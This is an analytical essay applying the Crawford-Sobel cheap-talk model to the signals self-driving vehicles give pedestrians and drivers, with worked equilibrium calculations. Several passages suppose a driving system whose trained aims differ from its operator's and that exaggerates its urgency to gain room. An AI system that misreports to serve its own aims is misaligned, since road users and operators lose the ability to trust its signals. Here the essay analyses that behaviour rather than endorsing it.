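# Does the Crawford-Sobel cheap-talk model limit what a self-driving vehicle can credibly tell other road users?

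## The parties, the messages and the question

Self-driving vehicles use lamps, displays, sounds and radio messages to communicate with the people around them. With nobody at the wheel, there is no driver to wave a pedestrian across, nod, or catch a cyclist's eye. Since the mid-2010s, carmakers and researchers have proposed replacements for these signals, from light bars to robotic eyes. Engineers call such equipment an external human-machine interface.

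A person outside the vehicle often has only a second or two to act on a message and no way to check it. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of such messages, in which a sender has some information and a receiver reads the sender's message before acting. The messages are cheap talk, which means they are free to send, commit nobody to anything, and can't be checked by the receiver. Crawford and Sobel proved that a sender who wants a somewhat different action from the one the receiver would choose can credibly convey only coarse information. If the theorem applied to a driverless taxi, no improvement in its displays would make a precise message believable to someone whose interests conflicted with the taxi's.

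### A taxi at a crossing

A driverless taxi on a two-lane street is two minutes late for its next pickup. It is approaching a crossing without traffic lights, where a pedestrian stands at the kerb. A car with a human driver follows some way behind the taxi.

The automated driving software, or system, decides how the taxi moves and often what it signals. The operator is the company or person the system drives for, in this case a taxi firm; for a private car it would be the owner. Road users are anyone outside the vehicle who receives its messages, here the pedestrian and the driver behind.

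A system has aims only in the sense that its design and training lead it to favour some outcomes over others, such as a short trip, a smooth ride or a low risk of collision. The operator's aims can differ. If the engineers rewarded punctuality a little more heavily in training than the firm's managers would have chosen, the system will go first at crossings more often than the managers would like. The pedestrian wants to cross soon and unhurt, and the driver behind wants to avoid hitting the taxi without dropping back so far that they lose time.

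The pedestrian chooses whether to go or wait, while the driver behind chooses a following distance, which can take any value from dangerously short to far longer than necessary.

### What the vehicles signal now

A lamp and a loudspeaker can make the same claim, so it is more useful to sort messages by content than by hardware.

The simplest messages report the vehicle's status. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) notes that Mercedes-Benz has received approval for turquoise marker lamps, which show that the automated driving system is in control. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, uses green indicators for the same purpose. Its *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) tells police and fire crews that green means autonomous mode is on, while orange, purple or unlit indicators mean it is off. The plan also asks tow crews to phone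 and confirm that the mode is off before they handle the vehicle, so Zoox does not want them to rely on the indicators alone. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the Zoox vehicle can drive in either direction and looks much the same from both ends, so it has colour-changing reflectors to distinguish front from rear.

In their industry survey, Tran and colleagues found perception messages, such as "I have seen you", mainly on concept cars. Jaguar tried artificial eyes that imitate eye contact, and Nissan designed lighting visible from every angle to show that its car had recognised a pedestrian.

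Intention messages are common on self-driving vehicles in service. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with California's utilities regulator in January, includes a safety plan showing the icon its taxis display on the roof when they yield to a pedestrian. The icon also implies that the sensors have detected someone, so it can carry two claims. Zoox's brochure *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025) advertises lighting that shows other road users what the vehicle will do next. Amazon's description of the same vehicle mentions turn signals and brake lights, which cars have long used to signal intentions.

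Hazard reports warn of a danger the receiver may not have noticed. Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) describes a roof icon of a rider getting in or out, meant to warn others that a door might open. It cites San Francisco's transport agency, which ranks collisions between cyclists and opening doors second among the types of collision that injure or kill. By January 2026, the boarding icon faced the rear and the exit icon appeared on all four sides. Waymo has also shown drivers behind its cars a yellow symbol for a pedestrian crossing in front.

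Radio can carry hazard reports where nobody has a line of sight. A V2X ("vehicle to everything") message passes between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or people. It could carry a number for the taxi's planned braking to the car behind. Tran and colleagues mention a European technical report on V2X as a framework that designers could adapt for self-driving vehicles' signals.

Advice tells the receiver what to do. Zoox has one recorded message to tell bystanders that the vehicle "won't move, you can approach", and another to ask them to stay back because it is about to move. Waymo can use its taxis' outside speakers to ask people to back up and give the taxi room, or to order someone to stop because the authorities are coming. Neither company publishes a message telling people to cross the road. Concept designers have been bolder. Audi showed a laser that wrote "Stop!" for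 pedestrians, and Mercedes-Benz showed a car that projected a crosswalk onto the road.

The system does not choose all of these messages. At Zoox, remote staff trigger every recorded announcement. At Waymo, staff select some announcements and the vehicle plays others on its own, and a rider can honk the horn from the app. When someone at the company picks the words, the sender is in effect the operator, so a difference between the system's aims and the operator's can do little to distort them. That difference can matter for the roof icon if the system has any discretion over when to light it. The system has no such discretion over a marker lamp that follows a rule fixed in advance.

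### The review of 620 publications

Researchers disagree about how much of this equipment anyone needs. To survey the debate, Tran and colleagues collected the field's publications from 2014 to 2025. They searched four databases in July 2025, screened 1,961 distinct records down to 512, and found another 108 publications through the reference lists of earlier reviews. The first author coded all 620 by hand. To find where the field agrees, they compared 55 review and taxonomy papers within the set. They considered pooling the numerical results but decided against it because studies used the same name for different measures and ran under very different conditions. They also compared the research with patents, concept designs, vehicles in service and regulations. Their review gives a good overview of the field but is a poor basis for judging any single design.

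The reviews clearly favour having a vehicle give information about itself and leave the decision to the road user. Pedestrians in some experiments prefer direct instructions, but the evidence on preferences is inconsistent. The argument against instructions is that they can be misunderstood and that one instruction may not suit several people at once. At the taxi's crossing, a sign reading "stopping" is true for everyone, but "cross now" might be right for the pedestrian at the near kerb and wrong for a child on the far side, where the taxi has no control over oncoming traffic.

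Whether vehicles need these displays is harder to settle. Critics argue that displays are unnecessary because pedestrians already read a vehicle's motion, and that extra signals compete for limited attention and encourage over-reliance. Defenders answer that displays can substitute for eye contact, correct misreadings of the vehicle's motion, and convey things that motion cannot, such as whether the automation is active. Virtual-reality experiments tend to support the defenders, while trials with physical prototypes give more mixed results. Tran and colleagues think that whether displays are needed is a poor question, and would instead ask when they help, whom they help and in which form.

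*eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which forty people each took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver, with and without a cyan light band that pulsed when the automated vehicle was going to yield. With the band, people in all three roles felt safer, trusted the vehicles more and reported less mental effort. The experiment focused on yielding because a slowing car is ambiguous. It may be giving way, approaching cautiously or responding to uncertainty about the scene.

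However, the experiment was designed so that the vehicle made the stop the band announced. It measured how people respond to an honest signal, so it could not show whether they would be right to trust one from a sender with something to gain. That gap seems typical of the field. Tran and colleagues classified 14 of the publications as examining malfunctions, misleading signals, overtrust and similar problems, and 89 as examining the content of messages.

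Tran and colleagues also found that vehicles in service use simpler signals than research and concept cars. Research and concept cars offer text, projections, animated faces and smiles. Companies with vehicles in service mostly choose light bars, roof displays and simple sounds, and Baidu and Pony.ai in China appear to rely mainly on the motion of the car. Regulators allow or require even less. Singapore was the only country in the data with a law in force aimed at self-driving vehicles' external signals, and it covers lighting that shows automated mode. China had a draft standard for marker lamps. A United Nations regulation requires symbols projected onto the road to be white.

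The review by Tran and colleagues does not support using Crawford and Sobel's theorem to explain these coarse messages, which would mean that road users would not believe finer ones. People must be able to read a signal at a distance, in rain and without training. Lighting law restricts colours, positions and flashing patterns, and manufacturers have to build the equipment at a tolerable cost and keep it working. Each of these constraints would favour simple signals even if the taxi and everyone on the street wanted exactly the same outcome. To support the model, the evidence would have to show that messages become coarser as interests diverge, but the review did not code publications for conflicts of interest between vehicles and road users.

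### What each party knows

The theorem depends on three ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

Private information is a fact that one party knows and another does not when they act. Suppose the system has selected a braking rate of 3 metres per second squared. The driver behind does not know this, but has some idea of how often cars brake hard from following many of them. A message informs the driver only if it changes that idea.

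An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour and belief in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour, given what the others do. Suppose the system reports its planned braking exactly, and the driver behind believes every report and sets the distance to match. Suppose too that the best distance for the system is somewhat longer than the driver would choose, because a rear-end collision would badly harm the taxi, while the driver's lost time does not affect it. The system then gains by reporting 4 when the truth is 3, and a driver who understands this gains by discounting the report. Exact reporting with full trust is therefore not an equilibrium.

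In one equilibrium, the driver ignores all reports, so the system has no reason to make them informative, and because they are uninformative, the driver has no reason to act on them. Economists call this babbling, and it is always a possible equilibrium in cheap-talk models. The interesting question is how much better than babbling the two can do. An equilibrium describes behaviour that would be stable once reached, but drivers and software may never reach it.

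Crawford and Sobel assume that the sender's aims are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. The meaning of a red light comes close to this. A driver with a green light goes through a junction at speed because the drivers on the side road know that red means stop, and know that others are counting on them to know it. In the example, the driver behind would know exactly how much extra room the system wants, the system would choose its reports with that in mind, and the driver would interpret them accordingly. Someone meeting a robotaxi for the first time doesn't know how much extra room it wants.

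### Two limits on a message

A lamp with two states can distinguish two cases, while a radio message can give the planned braking to two decimal places. They differ in transmission, meaning how many distinct messages a channel can carry to the receiver. Better hardware can increase that number.

A message's precision does not determine how much of it the receiver can reasonably believe. If the driver behind knows that the system has reason to exaggerate, the two decimal places may convey no more than "gently" or "hard", even over a clean radio link. A lamp with only two states may be fully credible. More pixels or bandwidth will not make a receiver trust a message, and a message that is hard to read at forty metres does not indicate a conflict of interest.

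The Crawford-Sobel theorem limits how much a receiver can believe a sender, in equilibrium, when the two want different things. The question is whether that limit applies to a self-driving vehicle's messages to road users when the system's aims differ in part from its operator's. The system and the operator are both on the sending side, so a difference between their aims does not by itself mean that either one's aims conflict with the pedestrian's.

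## The Crawford-Sobel model and the limit it sets

In the Crawford-Sobel model, a sender learns a fact, represented by a number t between 0 and 1, and sends a message to a receiver. The receiver, who knows only how likely each value of t is, reads the message and chooses an action, also a number. Both parties care how well the action fits the fact, but neither cares about the message for its own sake. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, identifies this indifference to the message as the assumption that makes the talk cheap.

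In the street example, t is the taxi's urgency, or how badly it needs clear road behind it. It ranges from 0, when the taxi is cruising with nothing ahead, to 1, when it is about to brake as hard as it can. The action is how much room the driver behind leaves, measured on a scale where a driver who knew t would leave exactly t. As before, the system favours somewhat more room than that.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of such a game is a partition equilibrium, in which the range of t splits into a finite number of intervals and the message reveals only which interval contains the true value. The number of intervals has an upper limit, usually written N\*, and at least one equilibrium exists for each number of intervals from 1 to N\*. The theorem is correct, but some statements in the original proof are false. Kono and Kandori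 (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, gave a counterexample to those statements and supplied a correct proof.

### The premises

The theorem needs all of the following.

1. Diverging aims. Whatever the value of t, the sender prefers a higher action than the receiver does, and the gap between them never falls below some fixed amount.
2. One sender, one receiver, one clean message. The sender knows a single number on a continuous scale, speaks once, and the message arrives intact.
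3. A graded response. The receiver can choose any action on a continuous scale. Each party has one best action for each value of t, and that best action rises as t rises.
4. Free and uncheckable messages. The sender can send any message whatever the truth is, at no cost, and the receiver cannot verify it.
5. No commitment. The sender chooses the message after learning t, and the receiver chooses the action after reading the message. Neither can bind itself to a rule beforehand.
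6. Common knowledge. Everything about the situation except t is common knowledge, including the size of the disagreement.
7. Equilibrium play. The parties have reached an equilibrium, in which the receiver draws correct inferences from how the sender uses its messages.

Several of these assumptions separate cheap talk from a related theory. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, points out that if the receiver could commit to a response, the problem would become one of delegation. If the sender could commit to a disclosure rule, it would become Bayesian persuasion, the study of how to design information to influence someone. If the available messages depended on the truth, it would become a theory of evidence. Both kinds of commitment make more outcomes possible than cheap talk does.

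The graded response in premise 3 requires both parties to want a higher action when t is higher, so they must have some common interest. If the system wanted as much room as it could get, however urgent its situation, it would always send whichever message got it the most room, and the driver would learn nothing. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who wants the demanding, better-paid post whether or not she can do it. She would claim high ability in either case, so her claim tells the employer nothing. The taxi's messages can mean something only because the system, too, can have more room than it wants. For example, a driver who hangs back a hundred metres from a cruising taxi may invite other cars to cut in.

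### Why a biased sender can say something, but only so much

A biased sender can sometimes convey information, even though the driver discounts whatever the system exaggerates. Farrell and Rabin trace the opposite view to the idea that a message must be precise to mean anything. If drivers recognise only a few broad messages, the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to benefit the system. For example, a taxi that would benefit from two extra metres of space would not benefit from a message that gets it fifteen.

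The same reasoning in reverse shows why the messages cannot be fine-grained. Sobel and Wolitzky both give the following proof. For any two amounts of room that drivers leave in an equilibrium, the system prefers the smaller at low urgency and the larger at high urgency, so it is indifferent between them at some intermediate urgency t\*. The system's ideal amount of room at t\* therefore lies between the two.

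Only taxis with urgency of t\* or less send a message that leads to the smaller amount, so that amount cannot exceed what the driver would leave at t\*. Only taxis at t\* or above send a message that leads to the larger amount, so that amount cannot be less than what the driver would leave at t\*. The driver's ideal at t\* therefore lies between the two amounts, as the taxi's does. By the first premise, the two ideals are some minimum distance apart, so the two amounts must be at least that far apart.

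Any two equilibrium responses therefore differ by at least the size of the disagreement, so only finitely many fit on a scale from 0 to 1. With a constant disagreement of 0.04, this argument allows at most 26 responses. The true maximum is much lower, as the calculation below shows.

The continuous scale in premise 2 matters because it makes small lies possible. Wolitzky works through a case in which the fact can take only four values, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the sender wants an action 3/16 above the truth. Honest reporting fails in this case. When the true value is 0, claiming 1/4 leads to an action 1/16 from the sender's ideal, while telling the truth leads to one 3/16 away. But if the disagreement were below 1/8, the nearest lie would overshoot the sender's ideal by more than the truth falls short of it, so the sender would report honestly. As the values move closer together, smaller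 lies become available and full honesty eventually breaks down. A fact with only two values, such as whether the automation is on, may therefore escape the limit even when the parties disagree, but the limit still applies to planned braking and urgency because they vary continuously.

### The standard case

To find out how coarse the messages must be, economists usually turn to the simplest version of the model. Every value of t from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The receiver loses the square of the distance between the action a and the truth, and the sender loses the square of the distance between the action and a point slightly above the truth:

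receiver's loss = (a − t)²

sender's loss = (a − t − b)²

The constant b is the bias. In the street scene, the driver wants to leave t and the system wants the driver to leave t + b.

If the driver learns from a message only that urgency lies in a certain interval, with every value in it equally likely, the driver must choose one amount of room for all of those values. The midpoint of the interval minimises the average squared error because it is the average value.

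A taxi whose urgency lies exactly on the boundary between two neighbouring intervals must be indifferent between the two messages. If it strictly preferred the lower one, taxis with slightly higher urgency would too, and they would stop sending the higher message that the equilibrium assigns them. The same reasoning rules out a strict preference for the higher one. Indifference at the boundaries is also all that the equilibrium requires of the system, because a taxi above the boundary wants more room than one on it, and a taxi below wants less.

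With squared losses, indifference means that the two responses are equally far from the system's ideal. Let the lower interval have length L and the upper one length U. The lower response lies L/2 below the boundary and the upper response U/2 above it. The system's ideal lies b above the boundary, so its distance from the lower response is L/2 + b and its distance from the upper response is U/2 − b. Setting these equal gives

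U = L + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Messages are therefore most precise at the bottom of the scale, where a report works against the system's objective of getting more room, and become less precise toward the top.

The lengths must also add up to 1. If there are N intervals and the shortest has length L, their total is NL + 2bN(N − 1), and therefore

L = 1/N − 2b(N − 1)

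An interval needs a positive length, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1

N\* is the largest whole number that satisfies this condition. It is seven at a bias of 0.01 and two at a bias of 0.1, where the intervals have lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. Two intervals require 4b < 1, so once the bias reaches 1/4 only one interval remains. The single message then covers the whole range and conveys nothing, even though the two parties still share a good deal of common interest. A disagreement of a quarter of the scale is large, but both still want more room when urgency is higher.

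The condition depends on the bias, so anything that changes the bias can change the number of credible messages. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (Kishishita and Tsujita, 2026) applies the same equations to an employee who wants more ambitious projects than the manager would choose, especially after a good assessment. In one example, the employee has two credible messages before anyone publishes an assessment. The number rises to three after a poor assessment and falls to one after a good assessment, in which case the manager learns nothing by asking.

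### A bias of 0.04, worked in full

Suppose the bias is 0.04. Four intervals are possible because 2 × 0.04 × 4 × 3 = 0.96, which is less than 1, but five are not, because 2 × 0.04 × 5 × 4 = 1.6. The shortest interval has length 1/4 − 0.24 = 0.01, and each later interval is 0.16 longer than the one before, so the lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The boundaries fall at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the driver responds to the four messages by leaving 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755.

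A taxi with an urgency of 0.18 meets the indifference condition. It would like 0.22. The message below gets it 0.095 and the message above gets it 0.345, both of which are 0.125 away from 0.22.

The lowest interval is tiny because the bias of 0.04 is just below 1/24 (about 0.042), the point at which a fourth interval becomes impossible. As the bias approaches that value, the lowest interval shrinks to nothing, so the driver never suddenly loses information.

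It would be useful to have one number for how much the driver still doesn't know. Residual variance, the driver's average squared error after reading the message, serves the purpose. When every value in an interval of length L is equally likely, the average squared distance from its midpoint is L²/12. Urgency falls in that interval with probability L, so the interval contributes L³/12 to the total. Adding up the cubes of the lengths for N intervals gives

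residual variance = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The term on the left is the error if the N intervals were all equal. The term on the right is the extra error that arises because the bias makes them unequal. For four intervals and a bias of 0.04, the two terms are about 0.0052 and 0.0080, for a total of about 0.013. With no message, the error is 1/12, or about 0.083. So the best equilibrium removes about 84% of the driver's squared error, and more than half of what remains comes from the unequal lengths.

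Equilibria with fewer intervals exist at the same bias.

| Intervals | Lengths | Room the driver leaves | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.21, 0.71 | 0.0224 |
| 3 | 0.173, 0.333, 0.493 | 0.087, 0.340, 0.753 | 0.0135 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.0132 |

Going from silence to two messages achieves about 87% of the total possible improvement. The fourth message adds almost nothing, because the taxi would use it only one time in a hundred.

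Suppose 0 on the scale stands for a gap of 10 metres and 1 for a gap of 60. The system then wants 2 metres more than the driver does. In the best equilibrium, the taxi can in effect ask for about 10, 15, 27 or 48 metres. The 2-metre disagreement leaves the driver with a typical error (the square root of the residual variance) of nearly 6 metres, almost three times the disagreement itself. With no message, the typical error would be more than 14 metres.

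That error comes from mistrust, and it leaves both sides worse off. If the driver could promise to leave exactly the room the taxi requested, the system would always request its own ideal and get it. The driver would always leave 2 metres more than they would like, for an average squared error of 0.0016, about an eighth of the error in the best equilibrium. But the driver has no way to make that promise. After an honest request for 32 metres, they would leave 30, and the system, which accounts for this, would request more.

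When the bias b is small, the residual variance in the best equilibrium is roughly b/3, so halving the bias about halves the driver's squared error. Within the model, only bringing the system's aims closer to the driver's reliably makes its messages more useful.

### A ceiling that better displays cannot raise

The result limits how well the taxi and the driver can do in equilibrium, but it does not predict that they will do that well. Babbling, the top row of the table, is an equilibrium at every bias, including zero. The theorem by itself gives no reason to expect the bottom row instead.

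A larger vocabulary would not raise this limit. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) restates the model with an infinite supply of messages, and the sender can still induce only finitely many responses, so different messages lead to the same response. Wolitzky gives a general argument for this. In any equilibrium, each message can be relabelled with the response it leads to. The sender then has the same choices as before, so the relabelled version is also an equilibrium, with one message for each response. At a bias of 0.04, the sender can induce at most four responses, so a lamp with four colours could communicate as much as any screen.

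Poor hardware can still keep communication below the limit the model sets. A lamp that is either on or off can support only the two-interval equilibrium. The table gives an engineer some reason to replace it with a three-state lamp, very little reason to add a fourth state, and none to add a fifth. The calculation leaves out visibility and the burden on the driver's attention, which may well matter more.

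The limit also applies only to the game as the premises define it. A different way of communicating can sometimes convey more information even when the bias stays the same. For example, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) showed in *Noisy talk* that a channel that garbles some messages can convey more than one that garbles none.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Most applied work assumes that the parties reach the equilibrium with the most intervals. Kishishita and Tsujita, for instance, state this assumption explicitly and justify it because everyone in their model does better in that equilibrium.

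In the standard case, that justification is correct if the parties compare the equilibria before anyone knows t. The driver's expected loss is the residual variance, and the system's is the residual variance plus b². Since b² is the same in every equilibrium, both parties rank the equilibria identically and most prefer the one with four intervals. Crawford and Sobel proved a more general version of this result under an additional regularity condition, which the standard case satisfies.

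Chen and colleagues, who include Sobel, do not find the argument compelling. The sender already knows t when it speaks, and senders with different values of t disagree about which equilibrium is best. At a bias of 0.04, a taxi with an urgency of 0.46 would like the driver to leave 0.5. Babbling gives it 0.5, while the four-interval equilibrium gives it 0.345. Chen and colleagues also object to calling the equilibrium with the most intervals the "most informative equilibrium", as is usual, because going from fewer intervals to more normally moves the existing boundaries as well as adding new ones. At the same bias, a driver who cared only about whether urgency exceeded 0.42 would learn this exactly from the two-interval equilibrium but only imperfectly from the four-interval one.

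Chen and colleagues base their own case for the four-interval equilibrium on a condition called "no incentive to separate", or NITS. If a taxi with the lowest possible urgency, 0, could prove its urgency, the driver would leave no extra room, and the taxi would miss its ideal by 0.04. An equilibrium satisfies NITS if this taxi does at least as well without proof. The taxi misses its ideal by 0.46 under babbling, 0.17 with two intervals and about 0.047 with three, so in each case it would rather reveal itself. With four intervals it misses by only 0.035, so NITS holds. Chen and colleagues proved that, under the regularity condition, only the equilibrium with the most intervals satisfies NITS. In the standard case, this is because an equilibrium fails when its lowest interval is longer than 4b, which is exactly when another interval would fit.

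The intuition behind NITS is that the system always has an incentive to overstate its urgency, so a driver has little reason to doubt a message reporting no urgency. If that message is believable, an equilibrium cannot last if a taxi with no urgency would benefit from sending it.

Chen and colleagues support this with two small changes to the model. In one, there is a slight chance that the sender always tells the truth and a slight chance that the receiver always believes what it hears. In the other, lying carries a small penalty. As the chances or the penalty shrink towards zero, only equilibria that satisfy NITS remain. Both results also require that the sender's message never goes down as t goes up. Wolitzky notes that it is unclear how much either the small changes or this requirement would narrow the set of equilibria without the other.

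Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reach the same equilibrium through learning. They put the messages in an order that both parties recognise, and require the sender to use higher messages for higher values and the receiver to respond to higher messages with higher actions. In each round, each party then adopts its best response to what the other did in the previous round. Their example has three messages and a bias of 0.05, which allows at most three intervals. Wherever the parties begin, the boundaries settle at about 0.13 and 0.47, as in the three-interval equilibrium. Babbling does not last, because a message that the sender has never used still has a place in the order, and the receiver interprets it accordingly.

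A second argument in the same paper repeatedly discards strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. It also predicts that if there are more messages than the equilibrium needs, the sender will use only the highest ones. On a ten-point scale of urgency with a bias of 0.04, the taxi would never report anything below 7, and drivers would understand 7 to mean that it needs hardly any room.

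Other ways of choosing among equilibria have worked less well. The standard tests in signalling games depend on how the receiver would interpret a message that nobody sends. They rule nothing out in cheap talk, because any equilibrium outcome can arise with every message in use. Joseph Farrell proposed a stricter test, which Chen and colleagues discuss. It rejects an equilibrium if some group of senders could announce "we are exactly this group" and all of its members, but nobody else, would gain from being believed. At a bias of 0.04, taxis with an urgency above roughly 0.78 could break the four-interval equilibrium in this way. If drivers believed the announcement, they would leave 0.89 instead of 0.755, and only taxis in that group would prefer this. But the test is too strict to choose among equilibria, because in the standard case it rejects all of them whenever there is more than one.

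Farrell and Rabin also doubt the broader idea that talk will convey as much as incentives allow. They describe an employee, Sally, who knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and who would earn more as a manager if she kept that knowledge to herself until she was hired. In one equilibrium she reveals it beforehand, but only if the employer interprets anything she might say, even a flat refusal to answer, as naming one of the tasks. A real employer would understand the refusal, which makes the more informative equilibrium less believable. The example lies outside the Crawford-Sobel model, but it counts against assuming that people will play the most informative equilibrium.

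They are just as sceptical of babbling. They argue that people who share a language start with the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. This fits some of a vehicle's messages better than others. A recorded voice asking people to stand back uses plain English, and everyone knows the order of the numbers on a screen. But a turquoise lamp or a pulsing band of cyan light has no ordinary meaning to someone who has never seen one. The arguments against babbling are therefore weakest for the abstract signals that companies tend to use on the road, at least until people have learned them. A driver who sees such a light for the first time may reasonably ignore it, even when the system could credibly convey its message.

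## Whose preferences must differ for the limit to apply

The bias in the Crawford-Sobel model is the distance between the sender's aims and the receiver's. A difference between the system's aims and its operator's is separate, because the operator is not the receiver. A robotaxi's aims could conflict badly with those of the firm that runs it and still match those of the driver behind it exactly. That driver could also find a robotaxi hard to believe because it serves the firm perfectly.

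With squared losses, the two gaps add. Suppose that at urgency t the driver behind wants to leave t, the operator wants the driver to leave t + b_O, and the system wants d more than the operator does. The system's bias relative to the driver is then

b = b_O + d

The theorem depends on b. The system's departure from its operator, d, affects the driver only as part of that sum.

### How a less loyal system can be more credible

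Suppose the taxi firm's bias is 0.10. On the earlier scale of gaps from 10 to 60 metres, this means the firm wants a gap 5 metres larger than the driver would leave. A loyal system (d = 0) has the same bias as the firm, so it can credibly send two messages, which split the scale at 0.3.

Suppose the engineers penalised holding up traffic more heavily than the firm's managers would, so that the system's ideal is 4 metres less than the firm's. Then d is −0.08, the bias falls to 0.02, and five messages become credible. An error of the same size in the other direction would raise the bias to 0.18. Two messages would still be credible, but the lower one would cover only the bottom 14% of the scale.

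| System's departure from the operator | Bias relative to the driver | Intervals | Residual variance | Driver's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 8.8 m |
| 0.08 toward the driver | 0.02 | 5 | 0.007 | 4.0 m |
| 0.08 away from the driver | 0.18 | 2 | 0.053 | 11.5 m |
| 0.20 away from the driver | 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 14.4 m |

In this example, a system that departs toward the driver by less than 0.20 is more credible than a loyal one. At 0.10 the bias disappears and exact reports are credible. At 0.20 the system's preferred distance is 5 metres less than the driver's, so it has a reason to understate its urgency, and its messages are as coarse as the loyal system's.

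The firm also gains from the system's disloyalty. In equilibrium the driver allows for exaggeration, so the average amount of room is 0.5 whatever the system's bias. A loyal system therefore gets the firm no extra room on average, and because its messages are coarse, the driver often gives room at the wrong moments. The firm's expected loss is the residual variance plus the square of its own bias. This loss is 0.041 with the loyal system and 0.017 with the one that leans toward the driver, so a firm that cared only about messages would choose the system that leans toward the driver.

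The system also drives the car, however, so a preference for less room than the firm wants may lead it to drive in ways the firm dislikes. The other driver also has to know that the bias is 0.02, because someone who assumes that every taxi shares its owner's aims will discount its messages as before.

When the operator is the one who acts on the report, the theorem's limit depends on the difference between the system's preferences and the operator's. Suppose a dispatcher reads the system's estimate of a delay and decides how much slack to put in the schedule. On a scale from 0 to 1, a disagreement of 0.08 would allow three messages, whether the system preferred more slack than the dispatcher or less, and a disagreement of 0.20 would allow two. *Legislative committees as information intermediaries* (Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013) uses the formula in this way. In its model, a lobbyist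 informs a committee, which may then decide on the legislature's behalf. The information lost between lobbyist and committee depends only on how much those two disagree, not on how much either disagrees with the legislature.

### Who the sender is

The sender is whoever knows the fact and picks the message. In a self-driving vehicle this depends on how the engineers divided the work.

The simplest design has one planner that chooses both the car's movements and its signals. The bias is then b_O + d, as above.

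Many planners don't choose signals. For *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving software that they hope to put on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. At each step it picks only a steering angle and an acceleration. A car built around such a planner needs a separate module to run its displays. If that module reads the planner's state directly and chooses messages to serve its own objective, the limit depends on the module's bias, not the planner's. Engineers could then build the planner to serve the operator and the module to serve the driver behind, which would make the messages more credible without making the driving worse.

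The separation holds only while the planner cannot influence what the module reads. If engineers trained the two together on a single reward, the planner could learn to pass on whatever state produced the most useful message, and its aims would again affect whether the limit applies. The theorem does not cover a module that follows a rule fixed in advance, because such a module does not choose its messages.

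The operator's remote staff can also control what the vehicle tells other road users, as at Zoox, where they trigger its recorded announcements. If the staff judge the scene themselves through the cameras, they are the sender, and the firm's own bias applies. If they rely on the vehicle's report of what it is about to do, the message passes through two senders, the driving system and the staff, and each may have an incentive to distort it.

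### When the system speaks through the operator

Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, analysed chains in which a message passes through any number of intermediaries, each of whom cares what the last listener does. In pure equilibria, where nobody randomises, intermediaries never improve on direct talk, and their order makes no difference. Making an intermediary more biased can remove outcomes but cannot add any.

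The reason is that each intermediary must be willing to pass on what it hears. *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) gives the general condition. With squared losses, it requires neighbouring responses to lie at least 2b_O apart. An operator who hears that urgency lies in an interval expects the midpoint and wants the driver's response to be b_O higher than that. If the next response up is less than 2b_O higher, the operator prefers it and will exaggerate.

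If the system has a bias of 0.02 and speaks through the firm, which has a bias of 0.10, responses must be at least 0.20 apart. With five intervals, the driver's responses would be 0.02, 0.10, 0.26, 0.50 and 0.82. The lowest two are only 0.08 apart, so the firm would never pass on the lowest message. Four intervals also fail, because the lowest two responses are 0.17 apart. Three intervals work, with responses of about 0.13, 0.42 and 0.79 and a residual variance of 0.010.

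That is worse than the 0.007 the system could achieve by speaking to the driver directly, but much better than the 0.031 that would result if the firm knew the urgency itself. A firm that depends on the system's reports is more believable than one with its own view of the road, because it knows only which of three intervals the urgency falls in. Its smallest possible lie would shift the driver's response by nearly 0.3, when it wants a shift of only 0.10.

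Randomising changes the result. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proved that for any sender bias, some self-interested intermediary biased in the opposite direction serves the receiver as well as the best neutral one could.

In their paper on committees, Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues illustrate this with a sender whose bias of 0.30 is too large for any direct communication. They add an intermediary with a bias of −2/15. In the street scene, the sender would be a taxi whose preferred distance is 15 metres more than the driver's. The intermediary would be the taxi's operator, which wants nearly 7 metres less than the driver does, perhaps because its contract with the city penalises it for slowing traffic.

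- The system reports "low" when its urgency is below 0.13 and "high" otherwise.
- The operator always passes on "low". It passes on "high" about 87% of the time and changes it to "low" the rest of the time.
- The driver leaves 0.30 after "low" and about 0.57 after "high".

Some urgent taxis end up in the "low" group, so the driver has to leave a fair amount of room even after "low", and a taxi with little urgency can accept that message. At the boundary of 0.13, the system's ideal amount of room is 0.43, halfway between the driver's two responses, so it has no reason to exaggerate. After hearing "high", the operator also has an ideal of 0.43, so it is willing to pass on either message.

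The gain is modest. Residual variance falls from 0.083 to 0.070, and the driver's typical error from 14.4 metres to 13.2. The gain also requires the operator's bias to oppose the system's by the right amount. By the conditions in the supplementary appendix, a system with a bias of 0.30 needs an operator whose bias is between −0.20 and about −0.07. Once the system's bias reaches 0.5, no intermediary can convey any information.

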